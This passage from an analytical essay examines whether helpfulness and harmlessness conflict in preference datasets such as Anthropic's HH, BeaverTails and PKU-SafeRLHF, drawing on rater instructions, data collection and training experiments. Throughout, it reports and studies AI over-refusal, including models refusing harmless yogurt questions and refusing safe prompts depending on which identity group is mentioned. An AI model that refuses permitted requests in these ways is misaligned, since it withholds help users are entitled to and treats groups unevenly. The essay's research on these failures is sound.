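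Some recent results fit the moderate form. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents helpfulness and harmlessness as two directions of change in a model's internal numbers and adds them in varying amounts. The similarity between the directions was consistently positive but moderate, and the trade-offs were mild. This is only indirect evidence about the goals, since the similarity might come partly from things like learning to write complete, polite sentences.

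OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) has more direct evidence. The older approach trained models to refuse dangerous requests. The new method judges the safety of the reply instead, and trains the model to be as helpful as it safely can. In a controlled comparison on safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method made replies more helpful whether the user's intent was benign, malicious or unclear. Safety improved on dual-use prompts, which have both innocent and harmful uses, and stayed about the same on the rest. A good deal of the old model's unhelpfulness was therefore avoidable. However, the researchers scored helpfulness only for replies they had judged safe. A working robbery plan would get no helpfulness score, so the comparison can't detect cases where the unsafe reply was more helpful. The result counts against the idea that safety must always reduce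 helpfulness, but it can't support the strong form of the view that the collection protocol produces the conflict.

### A trade-off that better examples did not remove

The recent finding hardest to reconcile with the protocol view concerns agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated across all the training configurations tested. A straight line relating the two scores accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once only moved the agent to a different point on the same line.

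This happened even though the training data included behaviour from models that scored highly on both safety and helpfulness. An agent could usually earn a perfect safety score and a high helpfulness score with a simple strategy, such as using its tools to gather information and then offering the user clear options without acting. If a poor candidate pool were the main cause of the trade-off, including such examples should have helped more than it did.

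The finding is equally hard to reconcile with the view that the goals themselves are opposed, since a simple strategy did well on both. The remaining possible cause is the training. DPO learns from which reply won each comparison, and good examples may have little effect if they are rare or if most comparisons reward something easier to learn, such as doing less. Agents may also differ from chatbots here, because taking an action can do harm that describing it does not.

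## Whether separate collection on different prompts creates the conflict

Workers who gave harmlessness labels for the HH dataset wrote different kinds of prompts from those who gave helpfulness labels, and mostly saw replies from an earlier, weaker assistant. They also steered conversations towards worse behaviour, while helpfulness workers steered them towards better behaviour. If preference models trained on one kind of label fail on the other, the difference in criteria is only one of several possible reasons.

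### The two tasks

Bai and colleagues recruited most of their workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They kept the ones whose conversations were varied and well written, guessing that good writers would also judge replies well. They often invited red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task because provoking a model can be upsetting. Some people therefore probably gave both kinds of label.

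On the helpfulness task, a worker asked the model for help with something it could do in text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision. The interface showed her two replies, and she chose the more helpful one. She then wrote her next message in response to that reply, and the model produced two more. Each conversation included about four such choices.

On the red-team task, the worker tried to get the model to help with something harmful or to use toxic language. The interface looked almost the same, but she had to choose the *more harmful* reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. In training, the reply she did not choose counts as the preferred one.

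The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons, all with the same early assistant. Later rounds used better assistants and added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-team comparisons. About 95% of the harmlessness labels are therefore for replies from the early assistant, compared with 37% of the helpfulness labels.

Asking workers to pick the more harmful of two replies should produce the same label as asking for the less harmful one, since picking either identifies the other. But the choice affects the rest of the conversation, because the chosen reply stays in it. Suppose each reply to a red-teamer is good with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A worker who picks the worse reply continues from a good one only when both are good, or 25% of the time, while a worker who picks the better reply does so whenever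 at least one is good, or 75% of the time. After three choices, the chance that all the chosen replies were good is 0.25³, or 1.6%, for the first worker and 0.75³, or 42%, for the second. The real gap may well be larger, since a model that has just complied with a harmful request is likely to comply again.

Bai and colleagues did this on purpose because they wanted workers to be able to trick the model fully, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour.

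### What Anthropic thought had gone wrong

Bai and colleagues said their early assistants habitually recommended therapy because training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. They had one assistant answer held-out prompts from both tasks during its training, and compared the preference model's scores for its answers with those for the replies in the original data. The assistant's scores reached the top end of the data's range on red-team prompts but stayed in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts.

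They attribute this to how easy it is to get a good harmlessness score. Replying with something like "I can't answer that" to a red-team prompt is probably enough for a very good score, so the assistant only has to recognise that the request is harmful. Learning to give good help with recipes, contracts and French verbs is much harder.

Collecting more of the same data wouldn't have solved the problem. If a bare refusal is the least harmful reply, an assistant that already refuses has nothing more to learn from that data. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. They called this assistant a "hostage negotiator". But their red-team conversations were designed to get more harmful as they went on. They say that, beyond the first exchange, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful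 request might look like.

Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the over-caution. This required no new harmlessness labels, so at least some of the lost helpfulness came from the balance of training prompts, not from what the raters valued.

For future datasets, Bai and colleagues recommended that workers choose the best reply available and so move the conversation in a beneficial direction. They mention a practical difficulty in a footnote. In early versions of the experiment, they had asked workers to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the *least* harmful reply. Workers occasionally found it confusing to do both, and this often led to errors in the data. Bai and colleagues thought clearer instructions would be needed. Another option would be to have one person write the provocations and another judge the replies.

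The recommendation is narrower than an admission that separate collection caused the conflict, though it is often taken as one. An assistant trained on the improved data would learn from better responses to a would-be bank robber. Its harmlessness labels would still come only from people trying to provoke it, so the data wouldn't show what harmlessness means when someone asks about leftover rice. The recommendation also changes the criterion from "least harmful" to "best possible", which includes some helpfulness. If the conflict then shrank, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

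### Labels that nobody gave

No pair in the HH dataset has both a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label. For each pair, the missing label might agree with the existing one or contradict it, so the dataset's true conflict rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Researchers who want both labels usually get them from preference models. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) took 8,000 HH conversations and had a language model write two new replies to each prompt. Separate open-source reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, which they call "evaluation oracles", then scored the replies, and the higher-scoring reply on each criterion was labelled as preferred. No person judged the new replies, so any quirk in the harmlessness reward model affects which replies the experiment treats as more harmless.

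*Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that the helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed 26.0% of the time on HH, which implies that they favoured different replies in 74% of pairs. This is close to a conflict rate, but it also concerns newly generated replies rather than the pairs that Anthropic's workers saw. The two models' scores were strongly opposed, with a rank correlation of −0.65.

The same paper gives a good reason to distrust the figure. When the researchers trained an assistant and asked it to put most weight on harmlessness, it refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different one penalised them. On a question like this, the helpfulness model presumably scores an answer higher and the first harmlessness model scores a refusal higher, so the pair counts as a conflict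 even though a person would struggle to see one.

The yogurt problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts really are harmful, but the two reward models agreed about as rarely there. The nearly identical agreement rates may therefore have different causes, and correcting the HH rate would not explain the low rate on BeaverTails.

### One dataset, three kinds of rater

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the missing labels. Suppose one reply in every pair is more "engaging", meaning that it tries harder to answer the request, and this reply wins in 75% of the helpfulness pairs but only 25% of the red-team pairs.

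A scorer trained on the helpfulness pairs can learn only to prefer the more engaging reply. It then picks the labelled preference in 75% of new helpfulness pairs but 25% of red-team pairs, where chance is 50%. A scorer that can also identify harmful requests can prefer the less engaging reply to those requests, and is right 75% of the time on both sets. A scorer that can't identify them averages 50% across the two sets however the developer mixes the data, because any gain on one set is matched by an equal loss on the other.

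No label in this dataset contradicts any other, because each pair has only one. What would the same workers have said if they had judged every pair twice? The Bradley-Terry formula makes the difficulty precise. Let h be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let c be 1 if the rater is judging harmlessness and 0 if she is judging helpfulness. Write the score advantage of the more engaging reply as

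$$r_{\text{engaging}} - r_{\text{other}} = a + b\,h + d\,c + k\,h c$$

In the helpfulness half, h and c are both 0, so the advantage is a. A win rate of 75% requires a = ln 3, or about 1.1. In the red-team half, h and c are both 1, and a win rate of 25% requires a + b + d + k = −ln 3. So b + d + k must equal −2 ln 3, or about −2.2. The data determine only this total, not the individual values of b, d and k, because h and c never differ.

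Whether the goals conflict depends on how the prompts are divided. For the three simplest cases, the table shows the share of judgements that would favour the more engaging reply if workers had also labelled the combinations missing from the dataset. The last column assumes equal numbers of ordinary and harmful requests.

| What reverses the preference | Ordinary request, judged for harmlessness | Harmful request, judged for helpfulness | Pairs on which the criteria favour different replies |
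|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of request (b) | 75% | 25% | None |
| The criterion (d) | 25% | 75% | All |
| Only the two together (k) | 75% | 75% | Half |

All three kinds of rater would have produced the same HH dataset, so a preference model trained on it would get the same accuracy on held-out HH pairs whichever kind had labelled them. Below-chance accuracy on the other half therefore doesn't prove a conflict, and neither does any other result that uses only HH labels.

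Imputed labels cannot show whether separate collection creates the conflict. If one scorer has learned to prefer engaging replies from the helpfulness half and another has learned the reverse from the red-team half, they disagree on every pair. The imputed conflict rate is then 100%, even if the true rate is zero.

The cases aren't equally plausible. It is hard to believe that the criterion alone creates the conflict, because then people judging harmlessness would mostly prefer responses that leave out information about yogurt. In the third case, the criteria favor different responses only when the request is dangerous, which is roughly what Bai and colleagues mean by a constraint. The first case fits a red-teamer who tries to provoke the model with insults, since an abusive reply is neither helpful nor harmless. The real red-team half contains both insults and prompts about robberies, so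 it is probably a mixture of cases that varies from prompt to prompt.

### How different the prompts are

The example works only if the criterion can be inferred from the request, and in the HH dataset it usually can. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the conversations in each half by topic. The helpfulness half had many conversations about cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness half covered topics such as digital piracy, alcohol and relationships. The only topic the halves shared was the conversation itself, with words such as "human", "assistant" and "help". Bai and colleagues found similar evidence using a detector that flags requests unlike those it was trained on. It could reject most harmful or strange requests when trained with few or no harmful examples.

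The separation isn't perfect. Among the red-team prompts, Chehbouni and colleagues found a group that were unlikely to provoke a harmful reply, including one asking whether time only flows forward and one asking what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. These are the closest examples in the dataset to ordinary requests with harmlessness labels. There seem to be too few to teach a model much, and the people who wrote them were still asked to pick the worse reply.

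Ordinary words can also indicate which criterion applies. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpfulness half. A preference model could therefore learn to favour refusals when a prompt mentions Muslims, even though no worker expressed that preference.

### Tests with newer models

Most of the early evidence came from models that are now outdated. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that its developer had already trained as an assistant. The study trained it with DPO on one half of the base HH data and tested it on both halves. A pair counted as a success if the model favoured the winning reply over the losing one more strongly after training than before. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%.

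Training on harmlessness lowered the score on helpfulness pairs to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness lowered the score on harmlessness pairs to 41.1%. The opposition in the HH data thus isn't confined to small or primitive models. Bhandari and colleagues also looked for pairs with flipped labels in the two halves and found none. This is weak evidence against a conflict, because only 0.86% of prompts overlapped, which left few places where a flipped label could appear.

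They ran the same experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, in which annotators judged each pair on both criteria.

| Training criterion and test criterion | HH dataset | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then tested on helpfulness | 38.1% | 51.4% |
| Helpfulness, then tested on harmlessness | 41.1% | 73.5% |

With joint labels, neither score fell below 50%, and training on helpfulness improved harmlessness considerably. This is roughly what one would expect if separate collection causes the transfer failure, but the evidence is inconclusive because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies. If many of the PKU pairs contain one reply that is worse in every way, training on either criterion will help with the other. Tsoi and Dönmez still found a trade-off on PKU-SafeRLHF when they shifted weight from harmlessness to helpfulness. Both kinds of training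 can improve on the starting model and still produce different models.

Bhandari and colleagues then continued training each HH model on the half it had not yet seen. The model that learned harmlessness first ended at 61.4% on harmlessness and 57.8% on helpfulness. The one that learned helpfulness first ended at 59.7% on harmlessness and 55.4% on helpfulness. A single model could therefore improve on both halves, though it lost some of what it learned first.

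During the second stage, they also measured whether the new data pushed the model's weights in the opposite direction from the old data. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (the same), the values were close to zero. They take this as a sign that the losses came mostly from indirect drift rather than direct conflict, though they call the evidence only suggestive. It is fairly weak, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, which also gives a value near zero. The result is in some tension with Tanwar and Atanasova's finding that the two kinds of training pull shared neurons in opposite directions, but the two teams measured different things in different models.

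### Breaking the link between prompt and criterion

A more direct test would keep the HH prompts and replies and change only which criterion goes with which prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar came close to this. They used a version of the dataset to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that ordinary pairs also had a harmlessness label and red-team pairs a helpfulness label. They could then vary

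$$\rho = P(\text{prompt type matches criterion})$$

At ρ = 1, every criterion stays with its usual prompts, as in Anthropic's procedure. At ρ = 0.5, the criterion cannot be predicted from the prompt. Three kinds of reward model were trained on each of six training sets with different values of ρ, and the models were always given the criterion to apply.

At ρ = 1, all three kinds of model did well on new pairs of the usual sort but scored just under 55% on swapped pairs, such as a red-team pair judged for helpfulness. The engagement example suggests why they did not score far below chance, as the models trained on a single criterion did. When a model is given both the request and the criterion, and both change whenever the preference reverses, it cannot determine which change is responsible. Its choices on swapped pairs are therefore close to random.

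As ρ fell, accuracy on the swapped pairs rose for all three kinds. Giving each criterion its own final scoring layer on top of a shared representation of the text helped. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also trained a version to discard whatever in that representation revealed the kind of prompt, and it did better still, especially when ρ was high. They nonetheless recommend changing how developers collect data, because a model's design can only partly make up for combinations it has never seen.

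The result shows that the link between prompt and criterion is enough to cause a failure on swapped pairs, and that loosening the link reduces the failure. It doesn't show that the two criteria agree, because a model that is given the criterion can learn to give opposite answers for the same pair. Its accuracy on swapped pairs would then rise even if the criteria conflicted on every pair. The extra labels are also synthetic, so the experiment can't show what Anthropic's workers would have chosen.

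### Removing one cue

Chehbouni and colleagues tested the link by training three older models on the HH data. They chose models without extensive safety training so that any caution would come from that data. They trained each model separately on the helpfulness half, the full dataset, and a filtered dataset that left out every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as the name of an ethnic or religious group. They then sampled 25 replies to each request in the XSTest benchmark and counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry".

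The models trained on the helpfulness half alone refused at most 0.13% of safe requests and 1.4% of unsafe ones. Adding the harmlessness half made the models refuse far more often.

| Model | Safe requests refused, full data | Safe requests refused, filtered data | Unsafe requests refused, full data | Unsafe requests refused, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.74% | 23.18% | 61.24% | 49.18% |
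| OPT 2.7B | 25.95% | 21.41% | 62.54% | 59.30% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.00% | 17.17% | 44.24% | 39.34% |

Filtering reduced refusals of safe requests by about ten percentage points for GPT-2 and four or five for OPT, but not at all for Pythia. If identity terms were the main cue for refusing, filtering should have reduced these refusals in all three models.

Refusals of *unsafe* requests also fell in every case. For GPT-2, the gap between the two refusal rates was 27.5 points with the full data and 26.0 with the filtered data, so filtering mostly made the model refuse less often and did not make it better at choosing when to refuse. The gap shrank by six points for Pythia and grew by about one for OPT. Part of the effect may come from having fewer red-team conversations in the training data. A fourth version of the dataset, with the same number of conversations removed at random from each half,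 would test this.

A second test is more convincing because it changes only the identity term. Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and rewrote each one 50 times, once per identity term. On the safe versions, GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the time when the prompt mentioned African Americans and 20% when it said "older". The differences roughly followed how often each term appeared in the two halves of the dataset, and filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term. It's hard to see how answering the same harmless question could be so much more dangerous for one group than for another, so these refusals look like a product of which prompts the harmlessness workers happened to write.

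Searching for "I'm sorry" is an imperfect way to find refusals, because it also catches replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". Chehbouni and colleagues noticed more of these replies after training on the full data. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of the replies from GPT-2 trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. Some of the apparent caution was therefore incompetence. When a model says it doesn't understand a safe question, the trade-off looks worse, even though the reply isn't a response to any danger.

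### What larger models can and cannot show

The engagement example implies that a model should handle mixed data better if it can recognise harmful requests. Bai and colleagues' mixture experiment fits this, since larger models did better on both kinds of data at once and were less sensitive to the proportions. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models often did worse than the specialists, but these models were small, and small models may be poor at recognising harmful requests.

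Tanwar and Atanasova also report retention, which is the share of test items solved by at least one of the two specialists that the mixed model also solves. It averaged 62% on safety tests and 57% on helpfulness tests, which they take as a sign that joint training destroys a good deal of learned behaviour. But when the specialists nearly always disagree, one of them is right on almost every item, so retention is almost the same as the mixed model's accuracy. On the XSTest requests that a model should refuse, retention and accuracy were both 86%. On those it should answer, retention was 68% and accuracy 64%. Low retention therefore partly reflects the mixed models' ordinary mistakes.

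The larger models' success with mixed data doesn't rule out a real conflict either. A model that has learned to take the request into account will do well on held-out HH pairs under any row of the rater table, even the row where every pair is a conflict.

Someone who thinks the goals really do conflict can similarly object that the engagement example shows only that the HH scores *could* arise without any conflict. That is fair, and the goals probably do conflict for requests like the bank robbery, because a working plan is useful to the robber however the data are collected. The objection is weaker for ordinary requests. In the yogurt refusals, the uneven treatment of identity groups and the failures on swapped pairs, models applied a rule from red-team prompts in places where no worker had been asked to judge harm.

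Human raters could supply the missing labels for a few thousand HH pairs at modest cost. They would need an option to mark two replies as equally harmless. If an answer about yogurt and a refusal to discuss it are both safe, a rater who must pick one has no basis for choosing, and if she picks at random, half of her choices will contradict the helpfulness label. On the red-team pairs, the result would depend heavily on whether the raters think a working robbery plan helps the person who asked for it.

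## Whether the instructions equate helping with complying

If "helpful" means giving the robber what he asked for, a working robbery plan is the more helpful reply. Whether raters read the word that way depends partly on their instructions, which differed considerably among the best-known projects.

### The wording in three projects

BeaverTails has the plainest wording. Ji and colleagues define helpfulness as how well a reply addresses the prompt, regardless of harm. In their example, a user asks how to make methamphetamine, and a detailed, accurate recipe counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. In their guide for annotators, they call the helpfulness ranking the "non-safety" order and say that law and morality don't matter to it, because the point is "to get the job done". If the user wants a plan for a crime, a more detailed and workable plan is more helpful.

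On requests like these, the definition requires an annotator who follows the guide to mark the recipe as more helpful than a refusal, whether or not she thinks a drug recipe helps anybody. She also has to rank it as more harmful, because another rule ranks every unsafe reply as more harmful than every safe one.

But the guide's criteria for helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes favor the same reply. Ji and colleagues told annotators that a bare refusal is safe, but that a reply with more advice, facts and moral guidance is safer. A safe, informative reply should therefore usually beat a bare refusal on both rankings.

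The HH instructions lean against equating helping with complying. Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers decide what "helpful" meant, but they also linked the helpfulness task to longer guidance. According to this guidance, the assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, but never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and should "politely refuse" highly inappropriate requests. A worker who asked for a robbery plan and followed the guidance would have to choose the refusal as the more helpful reply.

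The guidance also did not treat refusing as good in itself. In one of its examples, a user asks the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply counts as good if the assistant says it can't help because it can't search the internet, but it counts as more helpful if the assistant admits the same limit and then gives a rough price.

The opposition between the two halves of the HH dataset is therefore hard to blame on instructions that equated helping with complying. However, there is some evidence that workers did not always follow the guidance. Bai and colleagues warned them that the model often made up web addresses, yet report that workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. If a prominent warning about false links had so little effect, one sentence about refusing may not have done much either. That sentence also rarely applied, since few people on the helpfulness task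 asked for anything inappropriate. Partway through the project, Bai and colleagues suggested that their regular workers try requests that only look bad, such as asking the model to rewrite an angry email full of swearing in a friendly tone. They hoped this would help distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness.

The two projects also treat accuracy differently. Bai and colleagues asked for the more helpful *and honest* reply, and later suggested that red-teamers count factual errors about important matters as harmful. An accurate reply could gain on both criteria, which should make the two labels agree more often. Ji and colleagues told annotators to ignore correctness when judging helpfulness, and to consider it under safety only when the facts concerned law, morality or personal safety. Other factual mistakes affect neither label in BeaverTails, so accuracy does less to make the two rankings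 agree.

The third project shows how a change of priorities can produce an apparent trade-off. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the making of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Raters placed four to nine replies to each prompt in a single ranking. While labelling the training data, they put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. A much more helpful reply could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low.

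Comparisons made under a single order of priorities don't conflict with each other. But InstructGPT's raters were told to put helpfulness first during training and harmlessness first during the evaluation, so a rater comparing a robbery plan with a refusal should have picked the plan in training and the refusal in the evaluation. A model can then score worse in the evaluation for doing what the training labels rewarded. The effect on InstructGPT's overall results was probably small, since raters marked only about 7% of the training prompts they checked as having sensitive content. Ouyang and colleagues were considering putting harmlessness first in training too, mainly by teaching the model to refuse some requests, but they worried that it might then refuse innocent ones.

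### Three meanings of "more helpful"

These instructions use three different ideas of help. The more helpful reply can be the one that does what the user asked, the one that best serves the user's interests, or the one that is best overall, taking into account its effects on other people.

Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to write an online review of his café in the voice of a delighted customer. The assistant might give any of three replies:

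- It writes the *fake review*.
- It gives a *bare refusal*.
- It explains that review sites remove fakes and may penalise the café, and drafts a *customer card* inviting real customers to leave a review.

The fake review is the most harmful reply because it misleads people who are choosing where to eat. The other two are equally harmless. The table shows how one reasonable rater might rank the replies for helpfulness.

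| Meaning of "more helpful" | Ranking, most helpful first | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the user asked | Fake review, customer card, bare refusal | Fake review with customer card; fake review with bare refusal |
| Serves the user's interests | Customer card, fake review, bare refusal | Fake review with bare refusal |
| Best all things considered | Customer card, bare refusal, fake review | None |

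If raters see the three possible pairs equally often, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict on 67% of comparisons when "helpful" means doing what the owner asked, 33% when it means serving his interests, and 0% when it means the best reply overall. The request, the replies and the rater's values are the same in all three cases.

Only the ranking for doing what he asked requires almost no judgment. The ranking by interests depends on the rater believing that real reviews will do the café more good than a fake one that might get caught. A rater who thinks the site never checks could put the fake review first, and both conflicts would return. The overall ranking depends on the rater believing that misleading customers is worse than leaving the owner with nothing. A rater who thinks one fake review hardly matters could prefer it to a bare refusal, and one conflict would return.

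BeaverTails asks annotators to judge responses by what the user wanted. The guidance for the HH helpfulness task considers the user's interests by holding the assistant to the standard of a friend or an expert. It also includes an overall judgement about what the assistant should refuse. In the InstructGPT evaluation, "helpful" meant following the user's intention, including answering the question they meant to ask, but the final ranking was an overall judgement.

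The narrow definition of helpfulness probably doesn't account for most of the conflict in BeaverTails. If it did, unsafe replies should tend to get higher helpfulness scores than safe ones. Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and found that its scores on held-out data had no significant correlation with whether the reply was safe. One reason may be that many red-team prompts don't ask for anything forbidden. For example, if someone asks how to get rid of homeless people, an answer about affordable housing addresses the question and harms nobody, so the narrow definition need not create a conflict.

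The labels could still conflict strongly on requests for drugs or crime plans, even if the overall average doesn't show it. The result is also hard to reconcile with *Which Preferences to Train On?*, where a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model usually ordered BeaverTails pairs differently. That study used different reward models, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The safest conclusion is that the definition guarantees conflicts on some requests, but these figures don't show what share of the dataset they make up.

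A broad definition of harm can also create conflicts. Ji and colleagues told annotators that the assistant must refuse to give out private contact details even when the user says they belong to a relative, because it can't know who the user's relatives are. Under this rule, a reply that gives a man his own mother's phone number is unsafe. It also does what he asked and very probably serves his interests, so the conflict would remain under either meaning of "helpful".

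### How far labels move when the task changes

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) kept the data and the raters fixed and changed the task. They used 720 items from the HH dataset, 360 from each half. Each item had a conversation and two possible replies. The 33 raters came from a graduate computer science course. In one task, they rated each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies, chose one or neither, and said how much better it was. Two raters judged each item, and each did both tasks on the same items, at different times and in a new order.

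Raters agreed with one another at similar rates in both tasks. The two raters had the same preference on 54% of items when the researchers worked out preferences from the ratings, and on 59% when the raters chose directly. "No preference" was a possible answer in both cases.

Raters were not much more consistent with themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each person's ratings with her own direct choices and found the same preference in 60% of cases. In another 28%, she preferred one reply in one task but had no preference in the other. In the remaining 12%, her preference reversed.

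They also compared which items were ambiguous in each task, calling an item ambiguous if its two raters gave scores at least three points apart. This happened for about 10% of ratings and 13% of direct comparisons. On a scale where 1 would mean that both tasks produced the same set of ambiguous items, the overlap was 0.25, while two unrelated sets of about this size would score roughly 0.11. Most items that were ambiguous in one task were therefore not ambiguous in the other, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

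The conclusion is a little stronger than the design supports. Nobody did the same task twice, so some of the changes might have appeared even if the task had stayed the same. A person who is unsure which of two replies is better may choose differently the next time.

The experiment also provides little direct evidence about safety. Half of the items came from red-team conversations, but raters judged only the "quality" of the replies, a term the researchers deliberately left open to interpretation. The training session included examples of helpfulness, harmlessness and made-up facts. Raters gave no separate safety label, and the results don't distinguish the two halves of the dataset, so the experiment can't show whether either task produces more conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

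If 12% of preferences reverse when only the format changes, a study that rewrites the definition of "helpful" and finds 12% reversed has not shown that the definition matters. It would need a comparison group who label the pairs twice under the old wording.

### The defence of the narrow definition

Ji and colleagues told annotators to ignore the law because they treat helpfulness and harmlessness as independent qualities. They argue that separate rankings let developers balance the quality of information against safety. If the helpfulness label already includes safety, a developer can't see how much usefulness she gives up by choosing the safer reply.

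A small calculation makes the point. Let *u* be how fully a reply gives the user what he asked for, *d* the harm it does, and *w* the weight that a rater gives to harm when she judges helpfulness. Her helpfulness score is then

$$h = u - w\,d$$

Suppose the fake review has u = 8 and d = 4, the customer card has u = 6, and the bare refusal has u = 0. The card and the refusal both have d = 0. A rater who ignores harm has w = 0 and gives the fake review a score of 8, which beats both harmless replies, so both pairs conflict. With w = 1, its score falls to 4, which beats only the refusal, so only that pair conflicts. With w = 3, its score falls to −4 and neither pair conflicts. Changing w doesn't change how much the café owner would lose from a refusal or how many customers the fake review would mislead.

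There is a practical danger too. A developer who trains on both kinds of label usually gives harmlessness a weight of its own, say λ. If the helpfulness label already contains harm, the total becomes

$$h - \lambda\,d = u - (w + \lambda)\,d$$

and harm counts twice. Suppose the developer wants harm to have a weight of 1. If her raters ignored harm when judging helpfulness, the fake review gets a total of 4. It loses to the customer card but still beats the bare refusal. If they had already given harm a weight of 1.5, the fake review gets −2 and the refusal wins. The assistant would then learn to refuse more often than the developer intended. She couldn't easily correct for this, because she doesn't know what weight her raters used and it probably differs from one rater to the next. Real preference models don't recover such tidy scores, but they can still count harm twice. Putting safety into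 the definition of "helpful" may therefore lower the conflict rate while making over-refusal worse.

Ji and colleagues also tested their choice. They had annotators rank replies on a composite of helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared an assistant trained on those rankings with one trained on the separate rankings. GPT-4 judged each assistant's replies against those of the original Alpaca-7B. The last row shows an assistant trained with the separate helpfulness rankings but with a set of harm classifiers in place of the harmlessness rankings.

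| Training labels | Win rate on helpfulness | Win rate on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| One composite ranking | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Helpfulness rankings with harm classifiers | 74.0% | 64.5% |

They attribute the composite ranking's poor result to ambiguity, since annotators had to combine two judgements into one. That is plausible, but the assistants differed in more than their labels. The one trained on separate rankings also learned from labels marking each reply as safe or unsafe, and its training method adjusted the weight on harm during training. The version with harm classifiers used the same method and still did slightly worse on harmlessness than the composite-ranking assistant, so separating the criteria alone does not guarantee improvement on both. GPT-4 may also have judged helpfulness by a different standard from annotators who had learned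 to ignore the law.

Narrow questions may also be easier to answer consistently. In the first two weeks of Ji and colleagues' project, annotators judged safety and ranked the replies in a single step, and they disagreed so much about what counted as harmless that a large part of the data was unusable. The team then split the safety judgement into 14 specific kinds of harm and moved the rankings to a second stage. Agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. However, they narrowed the question about harm, and narrowing the question about helpfulness may not have the same effect.

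Critics can accept all of this and still object to how people use the labels. A ranking that rewards the most workable crime plan is a reasonable measure of compliance, but it is poor evidence that being helpful, in the way a friend or a doctor is, conflicts with being harmless. Even if the conflict rate in BeaverTails were much higher than Li and colleagues found, it would show only that doing what people ask sometimes does harm, which nobody in this debate denies.

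### The choice between the meanings

Much of this dispute is about what the helpfulness label should measure. Measuring what users lose when an assistant declines requires a label that ignores harm to others, while deciding which reply the assistant should give requires an overall judgement. A project can collect both, as PKU-SafeRLHF does. Then, even if the overall preference favours the refusal, the helpfulness label still records that the user would have found the other reply more useful.

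People also disagree about how often doing what users ask is bad for them. The definition based on the user's interests is the most informative here. It still lets a rater mark a harmful reply as more helpful when the harm falls on somebody else, so it doesn't remove conflicts simply by putting safety into both labels. Relabelling BeaverTails pairs under this definition would therefore help show how much of the conflict comes from equating help with compliance.

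The drawback is that raters would have to guess what is good for a stranger. The café owner may know his local review site much better than they do, and a rater who overrules him may be wrong about his interests. Some guesses are easier than others. Conflicts over a plan to eat nothing for three weeks should mostly disappear, because the plan endangers the person who asks. The conflict over the café owner's request might or might not disappear, and the one over the bank robber's would disappear only for raters who think the risk of prison outweighs the money.

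## Whether the replies on offer create the conflict

For a rater who judges by the café owner's interests, the customer card resolves his dilemma, but only if it is one of the two replies she compares. If she has to choose between the fake review and the bare refusal, she will probably label the review more helpful and the refusal less harmful, so her labels conflict, and she can't use them to record that a third reply would have been better than either.

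An annotator's labels depend partly on the *candidate pool*, the set of replies a project draws its pairs from. If every safe reply in the pool is useless, helpfulness and harmlessness will look opposed in the data, even to people who think the two usually go together.

### Where the replies came from

BeaverTails-30k, the smaller release of BeaverTails, has a very narrow pool of replies. Ji and colleagues generated all of them with one small model, Alpaca-7B, usually three per prompt. To make the replies differ, they set the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks unlikely words, to 1.5. At 1, a model uses the probabilities it learned, so 1.5 makes its choices a good deal more random. Annotators judged 57% of the replies unsafe.

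Sampling at a high temperature probably varies the wording more than the kind of reply. A model trained on few replies that refuse and then give useful advice will rarely produce them at any temperature. Randomness can also produce garbled text, and a garbled answer to a request for a drug recipe is safe only because nobody can use it.

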